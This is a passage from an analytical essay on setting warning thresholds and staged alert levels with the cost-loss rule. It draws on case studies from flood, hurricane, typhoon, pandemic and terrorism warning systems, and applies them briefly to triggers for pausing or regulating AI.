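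The problem affects actual proposals for AI triggers. Abaluck finds the threshold for a shutdown difficult to set because even a modest risk of extinction could justify one. Abaluck gives a figure only for a clear case, saying that regulators would have to act immediately if the risk of extinction within the next year exceeded 10%. Under the cost-loss rule, a year's pause that cost $1 trillion and halved the risk of extinction would be worthwhile if that risk exceeded about 0.024%, roughly 400 times lower than the 10% in Abaluck's clear case. Abaluck leaves the choice of threshold to a separate analysis. That analysis would need an estimate of *q*, since a 0.1% chance that the pause itself led to extinction would raise the threshold to about 0.22%.

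### Losses that cannot be undone

The cost-loss rule minimises average cost over many decisions. The port can accept an occasional expensive storm because it makes the same choice a thousand times. Someone who could be ruined by one mistake has reason to act at a lower probability. For a farmer who owns $100,000 and can pay $5,000 to avoid a possible loss of $90,000, the rule sets the threshold at 5.6%. If each halving of the farmer's wealth hurts as much as the one before, a common assumption in economics, the threshold drops to 2.2%.

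Richardson extends the rule to such cases by replacing money with "utility", a number for how good each outcome is to the person deciding. The best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The threshold is 1 minus the utility of taking protective action. A minister could in principle find it without putting a price on a life, by deciding what chance of catastrophe would be exactly as bad as the certain losses from a pause. If the answer is 1 in 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. Richardson expects most users to be risk-averse and so to have thresholds below *C*/*L*. But few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so ministers' answers might depend a good deal on how advisers phrase the question.

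The cost-loss rule also compares acting now with never acting, which leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose that when asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth, a mission to deflect it would have cost $1 billion if ordered that day or $1.2 billion if ordered two months later, with the same chance of success. Suppose also that astronomers would have known by then whether it was going to hit. Ordering the mission at once would have cost $1 billion. Waiting would have cost $1.2 billion only if the asteroid was going to hit, or about $37 million on average (3.1% × $1.2 billion). An impact would have done so much damage that the rule might have favoured ordering the mission at once, but waiting would have been better still.

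The same reasoning can favour acting early with AI. A company that delays publishing a model's weights by a month can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once other people have copies. If important test results are due within the month, a regulator can justify the delay at a lower probability than a permanent ban would require.

### Costs borne by other people

The threshold depends on whose costs and losses count. Suppose delaying a model would cost its developer $1 billion and prevent a catastrophe the model might otherwise cause. The developer can't lose more than everything it owns, say $500 billion, so for the developer the delay is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 0.2%. For the public, the loss is the full $820 trillion. Even if the delay cost customers and everyone else another $9 billion, the public's threshold would be about 0.0012%. At a risk of 0.01%, a developer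 that considered only its own money would release the model, although the public would be better off if it waited. For this reason, Abaluck wants outside regulators to control the trigger.

Officials can also bear too little of the cost of a false alarm. An official who orders an evacuation doesn't lose the wages that evacuees lose, and may order too many evacuations if only missed disasters bring blame. If officials published the costs and losses used to set a threshold, the people who lose money in false alarms could challenge it.

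### False alarms and compliance

The calculations so far assume that everyone who receives a warning acts on it. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, drop this assumption, starting with Aesop's fable. They price the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour at $10 each) and a wolf attack at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). The cost-loss ratio is 0.1, so the boy should raise the alarm whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to 90% of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers in the story stop responding after two or three false alarms.

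In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, every forecast probability from 0% to 100% is equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the threshold for issuing a warning. A warning system with a threshold of 30% therefore gets 30% compliance. If protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the model gives these results:

| Warning threshold | Warnings that are false | People who comply | Losses prevented |
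|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 21% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 17% |

The best threshold is about 58%, although the ordinary rule would put it near zero. With a threshold of 10%, the forecaster warns of almost every dangerous event, but few people listen. At 90%, most people listen, but too many events come without a warning. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify the 60% threshold the UK Met Office used at the time for its early warnings of severe weather.

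The more general model allows for high probabilities being rare and for different levels of tolerance of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, raising the threshold helps most when people are fairly tolerant and high probabilities are common. The best threshold is then about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts average costs by more than half and raises compliance from about 40% to 79%.

For rare disasters the benefit mostly disappears. If high probabilities are very uncommon and people are very intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold is high but saves less than 5%, because a system that requires near certainty hardly ever issues a warning. Roulston and Smith conclude that the Met Office's 60% threshold was probably a high threshold with little benefit when applied to extreme events. Their model is therefore a weak argument for a high threshold for catastrophe warnings.

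The link between false alarms and compliance is also an assumption. Roulston and Smith describe the actual relationship as poorly understood, and note that people may copy their neighbours or react mainly to recent false alarms. Mackie (2023) reports in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that people usually keep responding after a false alarm if they understand why it happened, although frequent false alarms weaken early action over time. An agency may therefore be able to keep a low threshold by explaining its false alarms.

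Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters publish the probability and let each user choose a threshold. That suits raisin growers and ports, which know their own costs. It works less well for people who find probabilities hard to use. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which people given probabilities made better decisions but still fell short of the best possible results. The approach cannot work for a decision that binds everyone, such as closing a port or halting a training run, because somebody has to set one threshold for people with different costs. The system can then lose political support after a false alarm, even if the law requires everyone to follow the warning.

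## Turning one threshold into several levels

An agency with a single threshold can only respond fully or not at all. An agency with several possible actions can respond in steps, because each action has its own threshold.

Suppose a flood would cause a loss of 100, and a town can take three actions, one after another:

| Action | Cost | Further loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 ÷ 10 = 1% |
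| Moving supplies | 2 | 40 | 2 ÷ 40 = 5% |
| Evacuation | 15 | 50 | 15 ÷ 50 = 30% |

The thresholds divide the scale into four levels: normal, monitoring, supplies and evacuation. The average total cost, including flood losses, is lowest when the town follows them (bold):

| Chance of flood | Do nothing | Monitor | Also move supplies | Also evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **0.5** | 0.55 | 2.35 | 17.1 |
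| 3% | 3 | **2.8** | 3.6 | 17.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.1 | **7.1** | 17.1 |
| 40% | 40 | 36.1 | 22.1 | **17.1** |

The calculation has to use the additional loss that each action prevents. All three actions together cost 17.1 and prevent a loss of 100, so a town that treated them as one package would take all three once the chance of flooding reached 17.1%. At 20% it would evacuate, although moving supplies and staying put would cost only 12.1 on average. At 10% it would do nothing, at an average cost of 10, although moving supplies and staying put would cost 7.1.

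False alarms can bring extra costs, such as carrying supplies back to the warehouse. In *Forecast-based financing* (2015), Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues include these costs when choosing actions. If a false alarm costs an extra *D*, the threshold rises from *C*/*L* to (*C* + *D*)/(*L* + *D*). If returning the town's supplies costs another 2, the threshold for moving them rises from 5% to about 9.5%.

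### The value of waiting

Another reason for having levels is that forecasts improve as the event gets closer. Suppose a storm would cost a port 100, full protection costs 10, and the chance of the storm is 8%. Tomorrow's forecast will put the chance at either 40% (with probability 0.2) or zero. Tomorrow will be too late to start protecting the port unless crews and equipment are already in place, which costs 1. The average costs are:

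- Doing nothing: 8% × 100 = 8.
- Protecting the port now: 10.
- Paying for readiness, then protecting the port only if the chance rises to 40%: 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.

The ordinary cost-loss rule favours doing nothing, because 8% is below the 10% threshold. Getting ready costs less than half as much on average.

Readiness wastes money if the forecast won't improve. If tomorrow's forecast is still 8%, the port still won't pay for protection, and its average cost will be 9 instead of 8. A small improvement may not be enough. If tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to be 12% or 4%, the average cost with readiness is 1 + 5 + 2 = 8, the same as doing nothing.

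The port can also work out when to enter each level. If tomorrow's forecast will be either 40% or zero, readiness is the cheapest choice when today's chance is between about 1.3% and 36%. Below that range the port should do nothing, and above it the port should protect itself fully at once. The readiness trigger is therefore far below the ordinary 10% threshold, but while the port can still wait, the trigger for full protection is far above it.

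Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, studied this choice for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. Lederer (2008) describes their model in *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*. Every six hours, the decision-maker either prepares or waits for the next forecast. Preparing early enough costs a tenth of the loss, and the cost rises towards the full loss as the storm approaches. The model estimates the chance of a strike from the tracks of 538 Atlantic storms between 1950 and 2002.

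Allowing for the value of waiting saved up to 6% in Norfolk and up to 8% in Galveston, compared with applying the ordinary rule afresh to each forecast. The savings were largest for preparations that take 24 to 60 hours, when a delay of 6 to 12 hours often brought useful information. In 10,000 simulated storms, false alarms fell by about 25%, but late preparations and strikes on an unprepared target became slightly more common.

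These savings are much smaller than the port's. Hurricane forecasts improve gradually, and waiting makes preparation more expensive. The model has no low-cost readiness step, although Regnier and Harr suggested adding preparations in stages. Their simple track model is also less accurate than the National Hurricane Center's forecasts.

In a conference paper, Regnier and Harr state the rule as "prepare when *C* is less than *pL* minus the value of waiting". To estimate that value, officials need some idea of how much the forecast will improve. *Information forecasting for hurricane preparation* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) proposes giving them this in an "information forecast". Past errors provide a rough estimate, because they show how much forecasts usually improve from one day to the next.

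An agency can also make waiting safer by shortening the time it needs to act. Kim and Bickel's *Roads or Radar* compares spending on evacuation routes with spending on better forecasts. A town that can evacuate in one day instead of two can wait for another day's forecasts before deciding.

### Readiness and activation in humanitarian aid

Levels are little use if nobody has agreed what to do at each one. In a British trial, emergency responders received rainfall alerts at three levels, for a 10%, 20% or 40% chance of rain so intense that it occurs about once in 30 years. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report that 86% of responders found the alerts useful, but only 59% acted on the lowest level, the advisory. Many were still working out their plans. In the areas studied, flooding followed only 9 of 36 advisories, and responders said they could do little more than raise awareness unless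 at least 70% of alerts were correct.

Forecast-based financing, which Coughlan de Perez and colleagues proposed for aid agencies, ties each forecast threshold to particular actions, sets money aside for them and specifies who must carry them out. The fund has to cover false alarms too, so an agency that expects to act twice in five years at €20,000 a time needs €40,000, even if one of those actions is unnecessary. The fund could still run out if forecasts triggered action three times early in the period. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues suggest that an agency could spend more cautiously at the start of a budget period and more freely near the end, but the same forecast would then lead to different responses depending on the date.

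#### How often to act in vain

A pilot project in north-eastern Uganda shows how an agency can choose a trigger without good data on costs. In *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2016) first set a danger level. They compared modelled river flow with flood reports from newspapers and disaster records, and chose the flow that the river exceeded only 5% of the time.

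They then asked Uganda Red Cross disaster managers how often out of ten they would accept acting in vain, meaning that no flood followed. The managers agreed on about half the time for three actions:

| Action | Time needed | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute water containers, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 days | 30 days |
| Dig drainage trenches around homes | 4 days | 90 days |
| Move food to storage on high ground | 7 days | 30 days |

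About a quarter of the Ugandan managers would not accept even one unnecessary evacuation, so the project dropped evacuation. In the town example, evacuation is worthwhile at a 30% chance of flooding, even though seven out of ten evacuations would be unnecessary. The managers also considered the damage a false alarm could do to their reputation.

An action counted as useful if a flood came at any time while it still helped, so the forecast could be off by several days. The researchers tested triggers at forecast probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. With only about five and a half years of daily data, they estimated a 24%, 19% and 18% chance, respectively, that more than half of the actions would be in vain in the long run. Raising the trigger did little to reduce the risk of too many false alarms. The paper points out that people often say 50% when they don't know, so the managers' answer of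 50% is also uncertain.

#### Red Cross protocols

A Red Cross society writes these arrangements into an early action protocol. The protocol sets out the hazard's effects, the trigger, the actions, who carries them out and their funding, according to the Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *Section 5*, part of a Red Cross planning guide. Anticipation Hub's *Forecast-based Action by the DREF* explains that experts from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) review the protocol before a committee approves it, and the money then comes from the IFRC's disaster fund. A society without a protocol can still ask for money when a disaster is imminent, but it must first write a plan and a budget.

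Readiness can cost more than the action itself. The Philippine Red Cross has a five-year typhoon protocol worth 535,290 Swiss francs. IFRC assigns about 60% of this, 318,890 francs, to stocks and yearly readiness work. The remaining 216,399 francs were for early actions, which the Philippine Red Cross began on 7 November 2025, according to IFRC's *Philippines* (2026). For protocols with budgets of up to 200,000 francs, IFRC's *Simplified Early Action Protocol* (2022) caps spending on readiness and stocks at 65%.

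Many other schemes lack steady funding for readiness. The aid organisation CARE found that most rely on short-term project money, which favours designing a framework over training staff, monitoring triggers and maintaining supplies. Without these supplies, reaching the readiness level won't speed up later action.

#### A UN framework for typhoons

The UN had 29 anticipatory action frameworks in 23 countries in June 2026, according to its humanitarian coordination office, OCHA (2026). OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025), which runs until January 2027, has up to $6 million from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) and another $4 million from partners. It covers three regions of the country and has three triggers:

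| Trigger | When | Condition | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | 3–7 days before landfall | A storm that could exceed 177 km/h is forecast to hit a covered region | Once in 5.7 years |
| Activation | At least 72 hours before landfall | The predicted number of destroyed houses reaches the region's threshold | Once in 3.4 years |
| Observational | From 72 hours before landfall until landfall | Winds reach 185 km/h and the activation trigger has not been met | Once in 4.5 years |

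Wind speeds are averages over ten minutes. Agencies must agree before they act on the observational trigger, and they consider whether damaging winds will cover at least half of a region. This trigger lets them act later if the earlier forecast was too low.

Readiness should normally be triggered more often than activation, because it costs less and leaves time for the forecast to change. In this framework, it is expected to be triggered less often. Even if activation followed every readiness alert, about 40% of activations would happen without one (1 − 3.4/5.7). The framework lets agencies activate directly in those cases, but they would lose up to four days of preparation. Lowering the wind speed that triggers readiness would give them those days more often, but would also cause more false starts.

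A readiness alert may also come too late to be much use. Before Hurricane Melissa in 2025, a UN framework in Haiti reached its readiness trigger on 21 October and its action trigger the next day, according to the World Food Programme.

CERF (2025) says that UN frameworks are meant for shocks that come about once every three to five years. This limits how often an agency spends the money, but not what share of its activations are false alarms. If storms severe enough to justify action came once every five years and the trigger was met once every 3.4 years, at least 32% of activations would be false alarms.

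### Austin's COVID-19 stages

Austin, Texas, used a computer model to choose the thresholds for its COVID-19 restrictions. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes four stages, from blue (advice on masks and distancing) through yellow and orange to red (a stay-at-home order). The city moved between stages based on the seven-day average of new daily COVID-19 hospital admissions. The researchers preferred admissions to case counts or deaths because case counts depend on how many people get tested and deaths come weeks after infection.

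The model looked for the cheapest thresholds that would give at least a 95% chance of having enough intensive care beds, then estimated at 331. Each day in a stage cost ten times as much as a day in the stage below, so one red day cost as much as ten orange days. The best thresholds were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. The researchers then compared this policy with four others in 300 new simulations of the year from October 2020:

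| Policy | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, set to protect intensive care | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, set to protect intensive care | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, set to protect total hospital capacity | 0 | 20% |
| France's thresholds, based on intensive care occupancy | 39 | 38% |
| Thresholds from a Harvard institute, based on new cases | 42 | 0% |

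With only yellow and red available, the city would have spent far longer in red. Much of the improvement came from replacing red days with orange ones, so its size depends on the assumption that a red day is ten times as costly as an orange one. France's system also had four stages, but it led to more red days than Austin's and a much higher chance of running out of beds, because it triggered red too late.

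In October 2020, hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive care beds from 331 to 200, and the researchers calculated that orange and red should start earlier. The city waited until admissions were rising before it announced the change, to avoid undermining public trust. It entered red on 23 December and left 48 days later, on 9 February. The number of intensive care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January.

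By 22 March 2021, Austin's county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 across Texas. The alert system may have contributed to the lower death rate, but the comparison doesn't account for other differences between the county and the rest of the state.

### How many levels to have

Each level should add at least one action, unlike some phases of the World Health Organization's influenza scale.

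A designer can estimate what a level is worth by comparing the plan with and without it. Without a level for moving supplies alone, the town would go straight from monitoring to evacuation at about 19%. At that point, moving only supplies would have saved it 5.6. The monitoring level saves the town at most about 0.3. If staff training and public explanations for that level cost more than it saved, the town could merge it with the next one. But monitoring may be worth more if it also improves the forecast, as extra telescope time did for asteroid 2024 YR4.

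Thresholds also need to be far enough apart for forecasters to distinguish them. With levels starting at 2%, 2.5% and 3%, the three orbit centres would have put 2024 YR4 at three different levels when their estimates peaked. And if a level's actions take three days, the gap should be wide enough that the forecast usually takes at least three days to reach the next level.

### When to step down

Using the same mark to raise and lower a level can make a group switch levels repeatedly when the forecast changes only slightly. Suppose the town has a single mark at 5%, and its forecast goes from 5.2% to 4.8%, then to 5.3% and 4.7%. The town would move its supplies out, bring them back, and do both again. The mark for lowering a level should therefore usually be below the mark for raising it.

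A designer can use the cost-loss rule to choose the lower mark. Moving the supplies costs 2, but keeping them in place for another week might cost only 0.4. They would still prevent a loss of 40 if a flood came, so the town should keep them there as long as the chance of a flood in the coming week is above 1%. It would move them when the chance reached 5% and bring them back when it fell below 1%. The designer can test the gap between the two marks by running old forecasts through the rules and counting how often the level changes.

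Similar reasoning applies to stopping an action halfway. Suppose the town has spent 1 of the 2 needed to move its supplies. Finishing the job costs 1 more and prevents a loss of 40 if the flood comes. If a half-finished move protects nothing, the town should carry on while the chance of flooding is above 2.5%. Agencies should set these stopping rules in advance, along with the triggers. The summary of the Philippine framework gives detailed conditions for starting but no wind speed at which agencies should stop if the storm weakens.

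A large gap between the thresholds for raising and lowering a level is less attractive when most of the burden comes from staying at that level, as with a lockdown. Austin's plan used the same thresholds in both directions but required at least two weeks in each stage. That minimum prevents rapid changes but can keep restrictions in place after they stop being useful.

Risk can also be low because of the restrictions themselves. Before relaxing them, officials need a forecast of what would happen at the lower level. In Austin's model, each infected person would infect an average of 1.02 others in red and 1.45 in orange if nobody were immune. Admissions that were low in red could therefore rise again after a city left that level.

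An agency can drop several levels at once. When the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth collapsed, keeping the asteroid at an intermediate level would have achieved nothing. If the danger hasn't clearly passed, an expiry date can make officials decide whether to keep the current level. In Uganda, the Red Cross cannot trigger an action again until the previous one has stopped helping, so a month of high forecasts triggers only one delivery of chlorine tablets instead of several. If a protocol is triggered in the same area in consecutive years, the IFRC may ask for a closer analysis of the trigger, because it intends the money for unusually severe events.

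## Deciding who changes the level and how much judgement they keep

After a designer sets the thresholds for raising and lowering a level, someone still has to act when a forecast reaches one. For asteroid 2024 YR4, the warning network IAWN issued a notice, as its threshold required, while the mission planners of SMPAG met and decided to wait.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger changes the level as soon as the forecast passes a set threshold. This protects against delay, because nobody can postpone the change to wait for another forecast. It also protects against political pressure, because a minister or hotel owner who dislikes the new level would have to get a published rule changed.

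An automatic trigger can't account for facts its designers left out. In Austin, for example, people had to recalculate the COVID-19 thresholds after hospitals cut their estimate of the number of intensive care beds. But the city then put off announcing the change, which is the kind of delay an automatic rule prevents.

An agency can measure whether an official's judgement improves on a rule. Suppose moving supplies costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if a flood comes. The forecast passes the trigger 100 times, and floods follow 20 times. An official who can cancel the move might do well or badly:

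| | Moves made | Cost | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancellations | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Official cancels 30 false alarms and 2 real ones | 68 | 68 | 180 | 112 |
| Official cancels 30 false alarms and 5 real ones | 65 | 65 | 150 | 85 |

Cancelling moves saves money only if floods follow fewer than 10% of the cancelled moves, because 10% is the cost-loss ratio. Floods follow 6% of the better official's cancellations and 14% of the worse official's. To check these rates, the agency must record every cancellation. No such record can exist for a catastrophe, so the case for discretion there depends on whether the official knows something relevant that the forecast leaves out, and whether the official stands to gain or lose from the decision.

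Many systems fall between the two extremes:

| Design | What happens at the mark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The action begins | IAWN's warning at 1% |
| Default with an override | The action begins unless a named official stops it and gives reasons | A 2009 proposal for lowering US terrorism alerts |
| Compulsory review | A named body must meet, but may decide to do nothing | SMPAG's mission planning |
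| Full discretion | There is no fixed mark | The US colour-coded terrorism scale |

Officials need a deadline for deciding whether to override, or they can block the action by never deciding. They also need to publish their reasons, or at least give them to an oversight committee if the reasons rest on secret intelligence. The default should normally be the option that is easier to reverse. For example, if an AI developer is about to publish a model's weights, the default could be a short delay. Proposed emergency powers over AI would also need rules on defaults and overrides.

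### The US colour-coded terrorism scale

The United States introduced its Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* lists the protective measures for each colour, including these:

| Colour | Risk of attack | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Train staff to use the system |
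| Blue | Guarded | Review emergency procedures |
| Yellow | Elevated | Watch critical locations more closely |
| Orange | High | Admit only essential staff to facilities |
| Red | Severe | Close public and government facilities |

Federal agencies had to take these measures. States, businesses and households were only advised to, and some measures, such as restricting access to a facility, were of little use to a family. In November 2010, DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) advised everyone to prepare an emergency kit and a family plan, stay alert and report anything suspicious. The national threat level was then yellow and the level for air travel was orange, but the advice was the same for both.

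The secretary of homeland security chose the colour after consulting a council of senior officials. They considered how credible, well corroborated, specific and imminent the threat was, and how serious an attack would be, but no fixed mark decided the result. A chronology from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gives every increase:

| Start | Level and area | Days | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
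| 10 September 2002 | Orange, whole country | 14 | Information from a senior al-Qaeda operative; anniversary of September 11 |
| 7 February 2003 | Orange, whole country | 20 | Reported plans to attack apartment buildings and hotels |
| 17 March 2003 | Orange, whole country | 30 | Attacks expected if the US invaded Iraq |
| 20 May 2003 | Orange, whole country | 10 | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
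| 21 December 2003 | Orange, whole country | 19 | More reports of threats around the holidays |
| 1 August 2004 | Orange, financial firms in three areas | 101 | Unusually specific information about targets |
| 7 July 2005 | Orange, mass transit | 36 | Bombings in London |
| 10 August 2006 | Red, flights from Britain; orange, other flights | 3 at red | Plot against flights from Britain |

The first five alerts put the whole country on orange for a total of 93 days without naming a city at risk. The national level never fell below yellow, so green and blue were never used. Air travel was still at orange more than four years after the 2006 plot.

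The colour didn't always track the likelihood of an attack. When DHS raised the level for mass transit in 2005, it said it had no specific, credible information that an attack in the United States was imminent. It lowered the 2004 alert partly because financial firms had added permanent protection. In 2006 it chose red partly to match Britain's level. Someone looking only at the colour couldn't tell whether the threat, the defences or a foreign government's alert had changed.

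GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by the congressional watchdog, found that DHS had not written down how it assessed intelligence, set the level or notified others of changes. DHS officials replied that it was hard to write procedures flexible enough for every situation. Many federal agencies and states first heard of changes from the media. According to the Congressional Research Service, the police chief of Portland, Maine, learned of them from CNN and got official notice eight hours later. Most federal agencies that answered GAO's questions already had high security and added little when the level rose to orange.

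Cities had to pay for extra policing without knowing whether they were in danger. A survey of 145 cities estimated that alerts cost them an extra $70 million a week, though GAO warned against generalising from such estimates. Some local leaders ignored federal advice. Philadelphia's mayor, for example, refused to close a street by Independence Hall because of the effect on traffic and tourism. In 2003 a commission set up by Congress called the system "largely marginalized", according to the Transparency Policy Project.

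Full discretion also left the secretary open to suspicion. *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), a blog post on the official review, mentions complaints that the government had used the scale as a political tool. Tom Ridge, the first secretary, later wrote that cabinet colleagues had argued for raising the level days before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether their reason was security or politics. The level did not change, but without a published rule, the public could not have told a political increase from a justified one.

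#### The 2009 review and the replacement

A task force reviewed the scale in 2009. According to its summary, reprinted by Security Debrief, the system had worked reasonably well for police forces, companies and local governments, which had written useful plans around the colours. The public was indifferent at best. Members split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but agreed that any scale needed written criteria, permanent staff, narrower alerts and a public explanation after each alert.

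They also found that the level went up more easily than it came down. An official who lowers it just before an attack will take the blame, while other people bear the cost of staying at orange. The task force proposed three levels, with "guarded" as the normal one. A higher level would lapse within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), William Webster, who co-chaired the task force, said the burden should be on those who wanted to keep an alert in place. Michael Chertoff, Ridge's successor, also favoured fewer levels. CBS News reported that he told the Associated Press the lower ones were unlikely to be reached in any reasonable time.

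DHS dropped the colours in 2011. According to DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System*, the new system began with two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent". Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains that each alert has an expected expiry date, and that the secretary can extend, amend or cancel the alert before then. The secretary still decides when to issue an alert, but must now make a new decision to keep it in force past its expiry date.

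### Britain's separate decisions

Britain gives the threat level and the response to different people. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), a group of intelligence analysts created in 2003, sets the level for international terrorism and then informs ministers, according to the Home Office's *Threat Levels* (2006). Security managers decide on protection for their own sites. The document matches the two scales only broadly:

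| Threat level | Usual response level |
|---|---|
| Low or moderate | Normal |
| Substantial or severe | Heightened |
| Critical | Exceptional |

On 30 April 2026, JTAC raised the national level from substantial to severe, the day after a stabbing in Golders Green, London. Both levels correspond to a heightened response, so the increase didn't by itself require new measures at every site. Under the US scale, a rise from yellow to orange made new measures compulsory in every federal agency.

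Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told a parliamentary committee in a letter titled *UK National Threat Level* that JTAC had made the assessment independently (Jarvis, 2026). The UK Government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) said that the attack was not the only reason for the increase, since the threat had been rising for some time. JTAC's independence makes it harder for a minister to raise the level for political advantage, but the analysts can still be wrong, and an increase the day after an attack will always look partly like a reaction to it. JTAC reviews British levels regularly, but they have no expiry date and nothing requires JTAC to lower them.

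### The L'Aquila earthquake

Italy's Major Risks Commission, a government advisory body, met in L'Aquila on 31 March 2009, after small earthquakes had shaken the city for months. A local technician had been alarming people with predictions of a large earthquake, and the head of Italy's civil protection agency had said in a phone call that the meeting was a media operation to calm the public. The seismologists at the meeting considered a large earthquake unlikely but said they couldn't rule one out.

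In an interview recorded before the meeting, the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. This was wrong, since a run of small earthquakes makes a large one somewhat more likely. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Some survivors said the reassurance had led their relatives to stay indoors that night instead of going outside after the first shocks, as local families traditionally did.

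In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

The scientists' forecast was defensible, but nobody was clearly responsible for telling the public about it. A better arrangement would have required the commission to publish the chance of a large earthquake over a stated period, with its uncertainty. Civil protection officials would then have decided what to advise and explained why. They might well have rejected an evacuation, because the chance was still low, but suggested a less disruptive precaution, such as sleeping outside after a strong shock. An international commission appointed after the disaster recommended setting probability thresholds for such measures in advance.

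Separating forecasting from decision-making also protects the forecast from distortion. Scientists who expect an official to overreact to a 1% chance may be tempted to call it negligible. They have less reason to do so if they are responsible only for the forecast and are held accountable for its accuracy.

### Pandemic phases and the pandemic emergency

The World Health Organization's 2009 influenza scale had a fairly precise rule. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in the communities of at least two countries in one WHO region, and Phase 6 also required them in at least one country in another region. The rule left out severity. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010) reports accusations, which WHO denied, that it had removed references to severity from its guidelines in April 2009, just as the virus appeared.

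The rule was less automatic in practice than on paper. In May, Britain, Japan and other countries urged WHO to consider severity before declaring Phase 6, and WHO did not declare it until June. Governments that thought the virus too mild for the top level had no severity measure to cite, so they pressed for a delay.

The director-general took advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. WHO kept most of their names secret to shield them from pressure, but the official review, by a committee reporting to WHO, found that the secrecy made people suspect WHO had something to hide. Many governments told the review committee that under uncertainty "it is better to err on the side of safety". An adviser who shares that view will tend to recommend the higher level, which may be reasonable, but the people who bear the burden should know that the adviser holds it. The review committee recommended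 a simpler set of phases and a separate measure of severity. In 2013 WHO cut the phases to four and told countries to base their measures on their own assessment of the risk.

The International Health Regulations, a legal framework of countries' rights and obligations (WHO, *International health regulations*), combine rules with judgement. Since 2007, countries have had to report any case of a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. For other events, they answer four questions: whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. They must report the event if at least two answers are yes. The old regulations had only a list of diseases, so a dangerous new disease might not be on it.

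WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", for an international emergency caused by a communicable disease. The disease must meet all of these conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
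- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and better-coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

In 2009, H1N1 met the first condition but probably didn't meet the second in most affected countries, so under these rules WHO could have recognised its spread without declaring the top level. The words "high risk" also allow WHO to act on a forecast, before hospitals are full. But the regulations give no probability for "high risk", so two careful committees could read the same forecast differently, and the director-general still decides after hearing from an Emergency Committee. Declaring the top level doesn't let WHO order lockdowns or vaccination, which remain national decisions.

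### Incentives to distort a trigger

Anyone who gains or loses from a change of level has a reason to influence the measurement behind it. An aid agency that receives money when a flood forecast reaches 50% may favour the forecasting centre with the highest estimate. In 2009 some vaccine makers stood to gain if the WHO declared Phase 6, because that would activate their contracts. In the 2003 budget year, US cities could use federal grants to cover some police overtime during heightened alerts, so their police departments had less reason to object to a vague alert.

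Scoring forecasters for accuracy gives little protection against exaggeration near the trigger. Suppose relief money is released when the forecast chance of a flood reaches 50%, and a forecaster who believes the chance is 46% reports 50% to release it. The expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.04², or 0.0016. If the forecaster lost $10,000 for each whole point of the score, the exaggeration would cost them $16 on average. An auditor can look for this by comparing how many forecasts fall at or just above the trigger with how many fall just below it. If forecasts of 50% are common and forecasts of 48% and 49% are rare, some forecasters may be rounding up to release the money.

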